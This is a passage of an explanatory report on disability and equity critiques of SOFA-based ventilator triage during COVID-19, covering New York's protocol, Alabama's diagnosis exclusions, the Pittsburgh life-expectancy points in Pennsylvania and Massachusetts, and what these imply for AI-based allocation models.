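# Disability and equity critiques of scoring-based triage, and what they imply for AI allocation

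## How a triage score decides who gets a ventilator

Scoring-based triage rations medical treatment when a hospital can't treat everyone who needs it. Staff use each patient's test results to calculate a score, rank patients by it, and treat those with the best prospects first. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many US states planned to allocate ventilators this way, most often with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores how badly a patient's organs are failing. Disability advocates challenged several of these plans under civil rights law, and researchers tested whether the scores predicted death and whether they did so equally well for different groups. Patients, regulators and courts have raised similar questions about the formulas that allocate donor organs and home care, and hospitals now face these questions again with artificial intelligence (AI).

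### Why ventilators run short

A ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough alone. American hospitals ordinarily have enough of them, but a severe pandemic could cause a shortage. In its *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, a state advisory body of doctors, lawyers, clergy and ethicists, counted 8,991 ventilators in the state, including a stockpile of 1,750. On a normal day hospitals use 85% of their own machines, which leaves 2,836 free, including the stockpile. At the peak of an influenza pandemic like that of 1918, 18,619 flu patients would need a ventilator at the same time, and the state would be 15,783 short.

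The Task Force warned that its method probably overstated the need. For a milder pandemic, like those of 1957 and 1968, the same model projected a surplus of 572 ventilators. But the Task Force also recognized that buying enough ventilators for a more severe pandemic would not solve the problem, because the state would lack the trained staff to run them.

Crisis standards of care are the rules a state or hospital adopts for when there is too little equipment or staff to treat everyone in the usual way. The Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* places them at the far end of a continuum. Under conventional standards, doctors treat each patient according to need. As a hospital runs low on what disaster medicine calls "space, staff, and stuff" (Walsh and Chakravarti, 2021, *Operationalizing Crisis Standards of Care*), it moves to contingency standards, for example by postponing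 operations and giving each nurse more patients. Under crisis standards, the last stage, the aim is to save as many people as possible, and some patients go without a treatment they would normally get.

### What SOFA measures

A working group of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine created SOFA after a 1994 meeting as a common way to record how organ failure develops over time. Vincent, Moreno and colleagues (1996) wrote in *The SOFA (Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment) score to describe organ dysfunction/failure* that the score was "designed not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications" (quoted in Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024, *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*).

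SOFA's designers accepted that any measure of organ failure would correlate with mortality. *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019) reviews later studies, which confirmed that patients with higher scores died more often. This link made the score attractive to pandemic planners. Planners in Ontario, Canada, built a triage protocol around SOFA in 2006, and the New York Task Force adapted its charts partly from theirs. The Task Force chose SOFA because it needs few laboratory tests and is easy to add up.

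Earlier research also seemed to suggest a natural cutoff score. MDCalc, an online library of medical calculators, reproduces figures in which a third of patients with a first score of 8 or 9 died, as did half of those at 10 or 11 and 95% of those at 12 to 14. *Worst case*, an early commentary on a pilot test of the Ontario protocol with the records of real intensive care patients, called the findings troubling. In the test, patients whom the protocol would have taken off ventilators had survived at substantial rates, and triage officers often disagreed about which category a patient belonged in.

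To work out a score, staff take the worst value for each organ system over the past 24 hours and read off the points. These are the original cut-offs, as Lambden and colleagues give them:

| Organ system and measure | 0 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs: oxygen ratio (mmHg) | over 400 | under 400 | under 300 | under 200, with breathing support | under 100, with breathing support |
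| Blood clotting: platelets (thousands per microlitre) | over 150 | under 150 | under 100 | under 50 | under 20 |
| Liver: bilirubin (mg/dl) | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | over 12.0 |
| Circulation: mean arterial pressure (mmHg), or drugs to raise it (micrograms per kg per minute) | over 70 | under 70 | dopamine up to 5, or any dobutamine | dopamine over 5, or epinephrine or norepinephrine up to 0.1 | dopamine over 15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine over 0.1 |
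| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | under 6 |
| Kidneys: creatinine (mg/dl), or urine per day | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or under 500 ml | over 5.0, or under 200 ml |

The oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air she is breathing. Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, and creatinine is one that builds up when the kidneys fail. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates how well a patient can open her eyes, speak and move.

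An invented patient with pneumonia is tiring on a mask ventilator, and her doctors think she needs a breathing tube and a full ventilator. Her oxygen ratio is 150 (3 points), her platelets are 90 (2 points), her mean arterial pressure is 65 without drugs (1 point) and her creatinine is 2.5 (2 points). Her bilirubin of 1.0 and normal consciousness add nothing, so her SOFA score is 8. She gets the same 2 kidney points whether pneumonia injured her kidneys this week or she has had kidney disease for ten years. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised version with rules for telling long-standing organ problems from new deterioration, but the pandemic plans predate it.

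### From score to decision

New York's protocol has three steps. Its stated aim is short-term survival, which means surviving the present illness. Researchers usually measure this as leaving hospital alive or surviving for 28 days.

Doctors begin by excluding patients with certain conditions. The New York Task Force limited its list to conditions that kill immediately or almost immediately, even with aggressive treatment. Other states went much further. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues found exclusion criteria in 11 of 26 state guidelines (*Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, 2020), and some lists named end-stage organ disease or severe dementia. A categorical exclusion is a rule that denies treatment to everyone with a named diagnosis, whatever their individual prospects.

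Our patient has no excluding condition, so her doctor sends her results to a triage officer (in some hospitals, a committee) who never meets her. The Task Force separated the two roles so that the doctor can keep acting for the patient while someone else decides who gets a ventilator. The officer uses her triage score, here just the SOFA score, to place her in a priority band, and everyone in a band has the same priority. In New York's colour-coded system, red patients (7 or less) come first, yellow patients (8 to 11) get a ventilator only if one is left over, and blue patients (12 or more) get other treatment or palliative care while the shortage lasts. Green is for people who do not need a ventilator.

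The patient's score of 8 puts her in the yellow group. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, a simulation study of six ways to allocate ventilators, lists Maryland's top priority band in 2021 as scores of 8 or less, which would have included her. Colorado's 2020 plan had four bands and would have put her in the second, which covered scores from 6 to 9. Maryland also added points for illnesses likely to cause death within a year, and other states considered longer periods.

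Within a band, New York settles ties by lottery, except that a child may go before an adult. The officer may not break a tie by judging which of two red patients is slightly healthier. The Task Force feared that such comparisons would set off "a war of all against all" among patients and reintroduce the health system's biases. Other states chose differently. Piscitello and colleagues counted six that favoured younger patients in a tie and five that considered first come, first served.

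Suppose a ventilator is free and she gets it. At 48 hours her doctor scores her again. If her score has dropped, even by one point, she turns red and keeps the ventilator. If it is still 8, she turns blue, which moves her from the middle band to the bottom. Even then, she stays on the ventilator unless a patient with higher priority is waiting. If one is, the officer chooses a blue patient to remove, again by lottery, and turns to yellow patients only when no blue ones are left. The test is harder at 120 hours, when she needs a score of 7 or less that is clearly falling to be red. A drop of fewer than 3 points over the previous 72 hours makes her yellow, and no change makes her blue. Further assessments follow every 48 hours. This kind of withdrawal was not unique to New York, as 22 of the 26 state guidelines discussed it.

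### How many plans used SOFA

Piscitello and colleagues searched for public state guidelines up to May 2020 and found 26 with detailed recommendations. Of these, 15 (58%) used SOFA for adults and three more used a modified version. *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak* (Fiest, Krewulak and colleagues, 2020) is a review of the literature on critical care triage. Drawing on that review, Walsh and Chakravarti put the share of published protocols built around SOFA at a similar 62.1%.

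Hospitals that had a triage policy relied on SOFA even more. *Ventilator Triage Policies During the COVID-19 Pandemic at U.S. Hospitals* (2020) reports a survey of hospitals with ties to academic bioethics programmes. More than half of the 67 that answered had no policy yet. Among the 26 distinct policies the researchers could read, 21 used a scoring system, and 20 of those used some version of SOFA. Half of the policies kept triage decision-makers out of direct patient care, as New York did, but only two required withholding ethically irrelevant facts about the patient from them.

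A count three years later gave similar results. Ennis, Riggan and colleagues (2023), in *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*, found written triage procedures in 32 jurisdictions as of June 2023 and named SOFA as the most common scoring system. None of the 26 early guidelines that Piscitello and colleagues read reported any validation, and the New York Task Force described its own protocols as "untested in actual circumstances".

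### Two ways for a score to be right

A triage score can be accurate in two senses, and a score can have one without the other. Here are ten invented patients, with their SOFA scores and what became of them:

| SOFA score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | lived | lived | lived | lived | died | lived | died | lived | died | died |

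Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher, meaning worse, score than a randomly chosen survivor. Pairing each of the four patients who died with each of the six survivors gives 24 pairs. The patient who died with a 6 scored lower than the survivors with 7 and 9, and the patient who died with an 8 scored lower than the survivor with 9. In the other 21 pairs, the patient who died had the higher score, so ranking accuracy is 21/24, or 0.875.

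A triage score's AUROC is 0.5 if it does no better than a coin toss and 1 if it is perfect. Statisticians also call this measure discrimination, but this report keeps that word for its legal sense. Walsh and Chakravarti treat 0.7 to 0.8 as acceptable and anything above 0.8 as excellent. The same score can do well with some patients and poorly with others. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports an AUROC of 0.77 for SOFA across several large intensive care databases, but Sherak and colleagues found 0.679 among hospital patients with COVID-19.

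Calibration is how closely the risk a score implies matches the share of people who die. Suppose the hospital takes a score of 6 or less to mean a 20% risk of death and a higher score to mean 60%. One of the five low scorers and three of the five high scorers died, so calibration is perfect. If the hospital had taken the same scores to mean 40% and 90%, ranking accuracy would still be 0.875, but the hospital would have overestimated every patient's risk of death.

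Now suppose that the survivors with scores of 7 and 9 both have long-standing kidney disease, which raised their scores. The hospital put the risk of death at 60% for all five high scorers, but the two with kidney disease lived and the other three died. So a score can be perfectly calibrated overall and badly wrong within each group, and a hospital short of ventilators would have passed over two people who were going to live. Ten patients are far too few to establish this about a real score. Researchers need thousands, with enough from each group.

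### Law, legitimacy and the chance to object

The federal government had set no binding rules for triage, and Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt (2023) urged it to do so in *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity*. Without such rules, people who objected to a state's plan turned to laws against discrimination. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination in any programme that receives federal money, which includes nearly every American hospital. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 applies the same prohibition to state and local governments, including health departments that write triage plans. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes with federal funding. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) of the US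 Department of Health and Human Services enforces these laws in health care. According to Ennis and colleagues, it relied on Sections 504 and 1557 when it pressed states to change their plans.

New York's protocol did not apply to people who used a ventilator at home every day unless they went to hospital. If they came in for treatment, the triage officer was to rank them with all other patients. The Task Force saw this as a balance between protecting vulnerable people and treating all patients equally. The rule might well give people who depend on a ventilator to live a reason to avoid hospital.

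A triage plan can be lawful but lack legitimacy. Legitimacy is the standing of a rule or decision-maker that gives people, including those who lose, reason to accept the outcome. New York's planners sought it by publishing their reasoning and, in 2011, holding 13 focus groups around the state. But only half of the 26 guidelines that Piscitello and colleagues reviewed reported any community involvement, and none explained how the state would check what hospitals did with them.

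Contestability means that affected people can, in practice, learn of a decision or rule, challenge it, and get it changed in time to matter. The New York Task Force recommended allowing appeals before a triage decision takes effect, but only on procedural or technical grounds, such as the officer overlooking a relevant clinical fact. Our patient could object that someone had copied her platelet count wrongly, but not that SOFA misjudges people with long-standing kidney disease. That objection could be considered only in the periodic review of past cases, which might help later patients but would come too late for her.

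Her case contains the four parts that any scoring allocator needs if the people it ranks are to have a say: a prediction target, a predictor, an allocation rule and a way to object. The target is the outcome the score is meant to forecast, which in New York was short-term survival. The predictor was SOFA. The allocation rule was the set of exclusions, bands, lotteries and reassessments that, together with the prediction, determined who got a ventilator. A hospital that replaced SOFA with an AI model trained on millions of patient records would change only the predictor, which wouldn't help patients already ruled out by an exclusion list. Someone would still have to choose the target and write the rule for ties and withdrawals, and a patient with a complaint would still need a person with the power to act on it.

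## Alabama: excluding people by diagnosis

Alabama's plan for rationing ventilators also used SOFA, but some diagnoses could exclude a patient before anyone calculated her score. Two disability organisations complained about this to OCR on 24 March 2020. Four days later OCR published a bulletin reminding hospitals of their duties under civil rights law, and it closed the case on 8 April after the state disavowed the plan.

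### The 2010 criteria

The State of Alabama's *Criteria for Mechanical Ventilator Triage Following Proclamation of Mass-Casualty Respiratory Emergency* (2010), an 18-page annex to the state's emergency plan, contains the rules. According to the magazine Government Technology, a state health committee approved them in April 2010, and the health department suggested that hospitals use them as a template. But if the governor proclaimed a respiratory emergency, every hospital was to apply the first of three tiers, and a hospital that followed the protocol in good faith would count as having met the standard of care.

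Under Tier 1, doctors would check every patient with a respiratory illness against a list of exclusion criteria. Anyone who met any of them would get supportive or palliative care, and the rest would get a SOFA score. A hospital that still ran short could move to Tier 2 and take excluded patients off ventilators they were already using. At Tier 3 it could add restrictions, possibly including age limits.

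The one-page list included cardiac arrest that did not respond to treatment, burns over more than 60% of the body, kidney failure requiring dialysis, and dementia. It did not include intellectual disability, which appeared two pages later in a paragraph on neurological conditions, under the instruction "Do not offer mechanical ventilator support for patients with end stage organ failure". The state wrote that people "may be poor candidates for ventilator support" if they had severe "mental retardation" (an older term for intellectual disability), advanced dementia or a severe brain injury. A few lines later, it called people with "severe or profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia" "unlikely candidates". Yet the paragraph ended with an instruction to judge patients by their earlier functioning and expected recovery "rather than by diagnosis".

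Someone could argue from that last line that this was not a categorical exclusion at all, but the rest of the protocol makes that argument much weaker. In the flowchart, staff would answer yes or no to whether the patient met the exclusion criteria, and a yes led straight to palliative care. A patient was blue, which meant no ventilator, if she had a SOFA score above 11 or met any exclusion criterion. The invented patient with pneumonia and a score of 8 would have been red, Alabama's second priority, and would have received a ventilator if one was left. If she had also had moderate dementia, she would probably have been blue with the same test results.

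State planners also wanted to predict more than survival. They wrote that triage required assessing the patient's functioning before the illness and the "likelihood that survival will produce a functional recovery". A man with a lifelong intellectual disability might recover from pneumonia as completely as anyone else and still be judged a poor prospect by that standard.

### The complaint and the bulletin

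The complaint came from the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program (ADAP), a legal advocacy office, and The Arc of the United States, a national organisation for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. They alleged that the plan violated the Americans with Disabilities Act, Section 504 and Section 1557, and asked OCR to act before any hospital used it. In ADAP's press release, *Disability Discrimination Complaint Filed Over Alabama's COVID-19 Treatment Rationing Plan* (2020), they wrote that hospitals had orders to "not offer" ventilators to people with severe intellectual disability, dementia or brain injury. This wording combined phrases from separate passages of the plan and left out the hedges, but given the flowchart, it was a fair reading of how the plan would work.

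Their example was Matthew Foster, a 37-year-old man with Down syndrome who had held a job for twenty years. "I have a right to live," he said when he heard about the plan. "I'm worth it." The state's criteria referred to severe or profound disability, and the state wanted doctors to consider how a person functioned at work. A doctor who read the criteria closely might well have given Foster a ventilator, but a tired doctor with only the flowchart might not have.

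The advocates challenged the rule before it had harmed anyone, when Alabama was not yet short of ventilators. Alabama Political Reporter's *Groups file complaint against Alabama's emergency plan for use of ventilators* (2020) reports that the state had 1,344 ventilators, with about 555 in use on any given day.

On 28 March, OCR issued a nationwide bulletin, HHS's *Civil Rights, HIPAA, and the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020). OCR wrote that disability law stayed in force during the emergency and that hospitals should not turn disabled people away because of stereotypes, opinions about their quality of life, or a belief that their lives are worth less. Hospitals should instead use an "individualized assessment of the patient based on the best available objective medical evidence" to decide whether someone is a candidate for treatment. Roger Severino, OCR's director, added that civil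 rights laws protect people from "ruthless utilitarianism".

OCR issued the bulletin as a statement of agency policy, without public comment, and it created no new rights. OCR noted that the law may not require an accommodation that would fundamentally alter a programme or impose an undue burden. It also warned that a federal emergency law might give hospitals immunity from some private claims, so a patient who sued could have lost without a judge considering whether the triage rule was fair.

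OCR also let doctors consider a disability that affects survival. Persad (2020), in *How Triage During COVID-19 Can be Fair to Patients with Disabilities*, complained that many news outlets had reported the opposite. OCR's wording supports him. A doctor who finds that a patient's advanced lung disease makes recovery unlikely is using medical evidence about that patient, unlike one who relies only on a diagnosis of Down syndrome.

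### What Alabama agreed to do

OCR announced the agreement in HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020). The state agreed to remove every link to the 2010 criteria from its websites, state publicly that they were not in effect, and comply with civil rights law. It also agreed that future crisis standards would not single out particular disabilities for worse treatment or use categorical age cut-offs, and that it would not interpret its current standards that way. The complaint had been about disability, but OCR added age because the 2010 criteria seemed to allow age limits.

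The Alabama Department of Public Health already had newer standards, the *Alabama Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines* (2020), dated 28 February, almost a month before the complaint. The old criteria were still on some state web pages, though, and OCR could not tell whether hospitals might still apply them. The new guidelines affirm the equal worth of every person, regardless of "functional ability" among other things, and give priority to the patients treatment would most likely save. But they contain no SOFA bands or other method of ranking patients for a ventilator, and they leave decisions to each hospital. The listed members of the working group that wrote them include no one from a disability organisation.

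The complainants noticed that withdrawing the policy left a gap. In The Arc's *Alabama Withdraws Discriminatory Ventilator Rationing Policy*, ADAP's legal director called on the governor to work with disabled people on clear guidance for rationing. Without it, a doctor who privately believed that people with Down syndrome were poor candidates for ventilators could act on that belief, and advocates would have no written policy to file a complaint against.

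### Why a label is easy to attack

Disability law clearly forbids rules that turn people away because of a disability. It may also forbid neutral rules that fall harder on disabled people, as Hellman and Nicholson argue about triage in *Rationing and Disability* (2021). Such cases are difficult because a challenger may have to establish what the planners intended, how unequal an effect the law permits, or what adjustment would be reasonable. Bagenstos argues in *Who Gets the Ventilator?* (2020) that explicit exclusions raise none of these problems, because the disability is the stated reason for the denial. He was one of the complainants' lawyers, so his essay is partly advocacy.

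A state's best reply would be that the law mostly protects people who are "qualified" for a benefit, and that in a shortage only those likely to gain most from a ventilator qualify. Bagenstos answered with *Alexander v. Choate*, a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court warned against making discrimination part of a benefit's definition. A state can require bus drivers to drive safely, even though this rules out blind people, but it can't make the absence of a disability the qualification. He allowed an exception for a disability that would stop the treatment from working or would kill the patient very soon anyway, provided doctors rely on the best objective evidence.

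Alabama's rule would have been hard to defend under that test. The paragraph that called people with severe intellectual disability unlikely candidates also put the average life expectancy of people with intellectual disability in the "seventh decade". The reference list is mostly triage plans, general guidance and medical websites, and none of its titles concerns how people with intellectual disability or dementia fare on ventilators. Using a diagnosis this way could have excluded thousands of people without improving the prediction of who would live.

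*Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* (Persad 2020) defends survival-based triage against Bagenstos. Persad thinks the law lets hospitals consider a patient's chance of surviving and even her life expectancy afterwards. Yet he too rejects state policies that exclude people because they need help with daily activities. Because the two sides disagree about so much else, their agreement here is good evidence that excluding people by label was the weakest part of the plans.

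### When an exclusion might be justified

Planners had reasons to want exclusion lists. Assessing each patient takes time, which Persad notes may be scarce in a pandemic. A fixed list should also lead two doctors to the same decision about the same patient. And some patients will almost certainly die even with a ventilator that could have saved someone else.

The argument that excluding patients by diagnosis saves time holds for conditions staff can recognise at once, such as a cardiac arrest that hasn't responded to treatment, but not for Alabama's neurological criteria. To apply those properly, a doctor would have had to establish how severe a patient's dementia was and how she had functioned socially, intellectually and at work. Calculating a SOFA score would have taken less work, and every patient who wasn't excluded would have needed one anyway.

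The criteria were also inconsistent. The main list included dementia without qualification, while the details specified "advanced" dementia in one sentence and "moderate to severe" dementia in another. Two hospitals could have treated the same patient differently, and both could have cited the protocol. Clearer drafting could fix that, but if the diagnosis did little to predict survival, a precise rule would only apply the same mistake to everyone.

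The best reason to exclude patients with a particular diagnosis is that they are almost certain to die, which is a prediction doctors can check. The New York Task Force confined its list to such conditions. Alabama's list went well beyond them and covered, for example, anyone on dialysis, although many people live on dialysis for years. Even a short list may be unnecessary. San Mateo County Health's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency*, a Californian policy, has no exclusion criteria based on age, disability or other factors, and everyone ordinarily eligible for intensive care stays eligible. Patients with almost no chance of survival can still come last because of their individual assessments. The policy shows only that planners can write rules without exclusions, and a hospital might find those rules too slow in a real surge. A narrow list of conditions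 that kill quickly despite treatment is therefore still defensible if planners publish the survival evidence for each one.

### What the early resolution settled

OCR closed the case through an early resolution, accepting promises before deciding whether anyone had broken the law. It wrote that it was "concerned" that the criteria "could result" in discrimination. The Arc went further in its announcement, claiming that OCR had made clear that such exclusions were illegal. OCR had signalled that view, but no judge had ruled on it, and a hospital in another state could still have argued the point in court.

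The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*, an entry in a database of civil rights cases, lists no court and records the relief granted as "none". Nobody received compensation. OCR did not announce any monitoring of hospitals, although it did announce monitoring in a later HHS agreement with Alabama's mental health department over a patient's confinement in hospital. The complainants said they would do their own monitoring.

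The case took fifteen days, while a lawsuit could easily have outlasted the first wave of the pandemic. It also gave other states a reason to check their own plans. The same coalition filed nearly a dozen complaints, according to DREDF's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020), including one that led Tennessee to an agreement in June. But HHS did not adopt a binding regulation on the subject until 2024.

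### If the exclusion had been a number in a model

The advocates could challenge Alabama's rule because it was on a public website and a person with no medical training could understand the phrase "unlikely candidates". Reading such rules was also part of their job. The Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program's *Alabama's Ventilator Rationing Plan* explains that the program belongs to a federally funded network that protects the rights of disabled people, and that it had national organisations and experienced lawyers as partners. Even so, the complaint came ten years after the state approved the criteria, when a pandemic had made them urgent. A patient in an emergency department could not have done the same. The regulator resolved the complaint in fifteen days, which is quick for a regulator, but the protocol first reassessed patients at 48 hours.

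Suppose Alabama had instead ranked patients with a model trained on hospital records to predict death, and the model had learned to triple the odds of death for anyone diagnosed with dementia. A patient whose risk would otherwise be 20% has odds of 1 to 4. Tripling them gives 3 to 4, a risk of 43%. If the hospital gave top priority only to patients with a risk of 40% or less, she would lose it because of her diagnosis alone, even though no policy document mentioned dementia.

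She might still have a legal claim. Bagenstos cites a case in which a federal appeals court found discrimination because the plaintiffs would have received a benefit if they had not been disabled. If her lawyers had access to the model, they could try to prove the same by rerunning it without her diagnosis. The hospital would reply that it was using the kind of survival evidence Persad defends. The argument would then depend on where the model's survival estimate came from. If doctors had often withheld ventilators from people with dementia, more of those patients would have died, and the model would have learned the effects of those decisions as if they were medical facts. Deleting the diagnosis might not help, because the model could infer it from a prescription for a dementia drug. She would then be challenging a neutral rule with an unequal effect, which is much harder.

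A model could also have been fairer than the 2010 criteria. If intellectual disability made no difference to survival on a ventilator, a model trained on good survival data should have given it a weight close to zero, and the diagnosis would have barely affected Foster's priority. Researchers could check that weight against the records of thousands of patients, which they can't do with a doctor's unstated view of who is a poor candidate. But ADAP's lawyers could find the problem in Alabama's criteria by reading a PDF. To find the same problem in a model, they would have needed the model, patient records, a statistician and a reason to suspect it.

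## Pennsylvania and Massachusetts: points for long-term survival

In spring 2020, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts drew on a model hospital policy from the University of Pittsburgh (2020). Unlike Alabama's criteria, the policy excludes no one who would normally get intensive care. But it bases triage scores partly on how long patients can expect to live after leaving hospital. Disability advocates objected that this penalised people for conditions they already had, even when those conditions did not affect whether a ventilator would save them.

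### The Pittsburgh model

Douglas White, a doctor at Pittsburgh, developed the policy from a framework he and three colleagues published in 2009. It spread quickly. Suresh wrote in *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?* that hundreds of hospitals had adopted it or were adopting it.

In the version of 3 April 2020, a triage team gives each patient points for her SOFA score and adds more if doctors expect her to die within five years even if the treatment works:

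| Points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | under 6 | 6–8 | 9–11 | 12 or more |
| Life expectancy after successful treatment | – | under 5 years | – | death likely within 1 year |

Totals run from 1 to 8, and patients with the lowest totals get priority. A hospital can rank patients by total or sort them into three priority bands: red (1 to 3), orange (4 or 5) and yellow (6 to 8). New York would have put the hypothetical pneumonia patient with a SOFA score of 8 in its middle band. Under this system she gets 2 points and falls in the red band, provided she has no illness that limits her life expectancy to under five years.

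Hospitals break ties by age, favouring people aged 12 to 40, then those aged 41 to 60, 61 to 75, and over 75. White considers this fair because younger people have had the least chance to live through life's stages. Hospitals may also favour staff who are vital to acute care. If patients in the same colour band are still tied, the one with the lower total score goes first, and a lottery settles any remaining ties. A 40-year-old with a SOFA score of 11 and a 41-year-old with a score of 5 are both in the red band if neither has a life-limiting illness, so the 40-year-old gets the ventilator despite being much sicker.

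The SOFA bands were also less settled than the table suggests. A patient with a SOFA score of 12 got 3 points in the version of 21 March, but 4 in the version published five days later with an article in *JAMA*.

### How the added points reverse the order

Suppose two patients, Ann and Ben, both need the last ventilator. Ann has no chronic illness. Ben has a heart condition that his doctors expect to kill him within five years.

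| | SOFA score | Points for SOFA | Points for life expectancy | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | red |
| Ben | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | orange |

Ben is more likely than Ann to leave the hospital alive, since patients with lower SOFA scores died less often in the figures that MDCalc reproduces. But Ann gets the ventilator. Ben would have had the lower total without the points for life expectancy.

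The points for death within a year have an even larger effect, because they outweigh the whole SOFA scale. A patient with a SOFA score of 4 who probably has ten months to live gets 5 points. A patient with a SOFA score of 13 and no chronic illness gets 4, although in the same figures nearly all patients with scores that high died. A hospital that ranks by total points would treat the patient with the SOFA score of 13 first, while one that uses colour bands would put both patients in the orange band and compare their ages.

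White intended long-term prospects to count. In the March versions, he called counting only the patients who leave hospital alive "a thin conception of doing the greatest good for the greatest number". He also wanted to save life-years, the total number of years that survivors go on to live.

Saving more life-years can mean saving fewer lives. Suppose a hospital has 20 ventilators and 40 patients who will die without one. Twenty are like Ann, with a 50% chance of surviving on a ventilator and 20 years to live if they do. The other 20 are like Ben, with a 75% chance of surviving and four years to live if they do. Under the Pittsburgh model, the patients like Ann get the ventilators, so 10 people survive and live 200 years between them. If the hospital went by the chance of survival alone, 15 people would survive and live 60 years between them. The added points therefore save 140 more life-years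 but five fewer lives, and even with perfect forecasts, someone would have to decide whether that is better.

The points don't always increase the number of life-years saved. If the patients like Ann were in their eighties and had only six years to live, their 10 survivors would also live 60 years in total. The hospital would have saved five fewer people without gaining any life-years, because a life expectancy of six years earns the same zero points as one of sixty.

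### The Pennsylvania complaint

Pennsylvania's first guidelines, dated 22 March 2020, used this scoring system with a list of conditions. A patient got 2 points for moderate dementia, end-stage kidney disease, moderately severe chronic lung disease, or cancer with an expected survival of under ten years. Severe dementia and the most serious heart and lung disease added 4 points. The state also subtracted 2 points for a pregnancy far enough along for the fetus to survive outside the womb.

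The state's protection and advocacy agency for disabled people had asked the governor on 27 March to involve them in writing the rules. The governor publicly promised not to discriminate but did not share the guidelines, and the agency learned of them from a news report four days later. On 3 April, Disability Rights Pennsylvania (2020) and other groups complained to OCR.

The advocates' best argument was arithmetical. A patient who starts with 2 points for a chronic condition can be red only if her SOFA score is under 6. Someone who needs a ventilator will often have 3 or 4 SOFA points from her lungs alone, so she can have only one or two more from the rest of her body. A patient who starts with 4 points can never be red. So if a hospital had only enough ventilators for red patients, the added points would work much like an exclusion list. The advocates wrote that a patient with a listed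 condition had little or no chance of being red, which was a slight overstatement for patients who start with 2 points.

They also distrusted the forecasts, writing that disabled people often outlive their doctors' predictions by decades. Their example was Gina Marie Coccia, a 55-year-old woman with an intellectual disability, diabetes, lung disease and congestive heart failure, who lived with her mother. Intellectual disability and diabetes were not on the state's list, but her heart and lung conditions might have earned her points, depending on their severity.

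Disability Rights Pennsylvania asked OCR to stop hospitals from considering short-term or long-term survival when a patient would survive in the immediate term with treatment. That would have ruled out most uses of SOFA as well as the points for chronic illness, since hospitals use SOFA to choose among patients who could all benefit.

### What Pennsylvania removed and what it kept

Pennsylvania published revised guidelines on 13 April, and OCR closed the case three days later. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020), the state had removed the criteria that automatically gave people with particular disabilities lower priority. It had also added the standards from OCR's March bulletin, which require individual assessments and bar decisions based on stereotypes or quality of life. OCR made no finding of liability and kept the right to act if a hospital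 applied the new rules in a discriminatory way.

The state kept the points for life expectancy. The television station FOX43 reported that scores would still depend on patients' chances of surviving the next year and the next five years, and that the state still aimed to save life-years. Ben would still have had 4 points and ranked behind Ann.

But a doctor could no longer give him those points just because his condition was on a list. The Pittsburgh team had made the same change in its 3 April version, after consulting disability rights experts, who feared doctors would apply lists as blanket judgments. The change should help a patient whose condition is milder than its name suggests. The team also replaced the ten-year threshold for cancer with the general five-year one, so someone with cancer and eight years to live would no longer get any points.

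Individual assessment has a drawback too, because it is harder to challenge. A family can object that their father's dementia is mild if a list gives 2 points for moderate dementia, but if a doctor judges that he has less than five years to live, they must dispute a prediction, and quickly. Under the Pittsburgh model, triage teams try to finish the first assessment within 90 minutes. A family can appeal that first decision only by claiming that the team miscalculated the score or misused a tie-breaker. The team checks by recalculating, so it could confirm that 2 plus 2 is 4 without reconsidering whether Ben has five years left.

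If the hospital later wants to take a patient off a ventilator, the family has a better chance to object. A committee independent of the triage team and the patient's own doctors hears the appeal, but it can't consider objections to the scoring system itself.

A notice to Pennsylvania care providers, *Civil Rights Complaint Filed by Disability Rights PA Resulted in Progress*, presented the outcome as a gain. Disabled people interviewed for WITF's *Pa. finalizes plan for deciding who gets life-saving care if hospitals overwhelmed* (2020) were less satisfied and thought a fair system would ignore any condition a patient had before catching COVID-19.

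### How Massachusetts revised its plan

The Massachusetts Department of Public Health (2020) approved its plan on 7 April, four days after the Pennsylvania complaint, and revised it within two weeks. State officials described the changes as clarifications. The officials were responding to hospitals that had to apply the plan and especially to members and representatives of vulnerable and marginalised communities.

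In its revisions that year, Massachusetts banned quality-adjusted life years, which count a year lived in poor health as less than a full year. It also required at least two clinicians to assess patients with certain diagnoses before a hospital denied them care, preferably including one who knew the condition well. This is a sensible response to the problem individual assessment created in Pennsylvania, because an intensive care doctor may know little about how long people with a rare disability live. But a hospital might struggle to find a specialist in time during a surge. The state also limited the SOFA points that chronic kidney disease could add, partly because of its effect on Black patients.

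### Saving lives, saving years and judging quality of life

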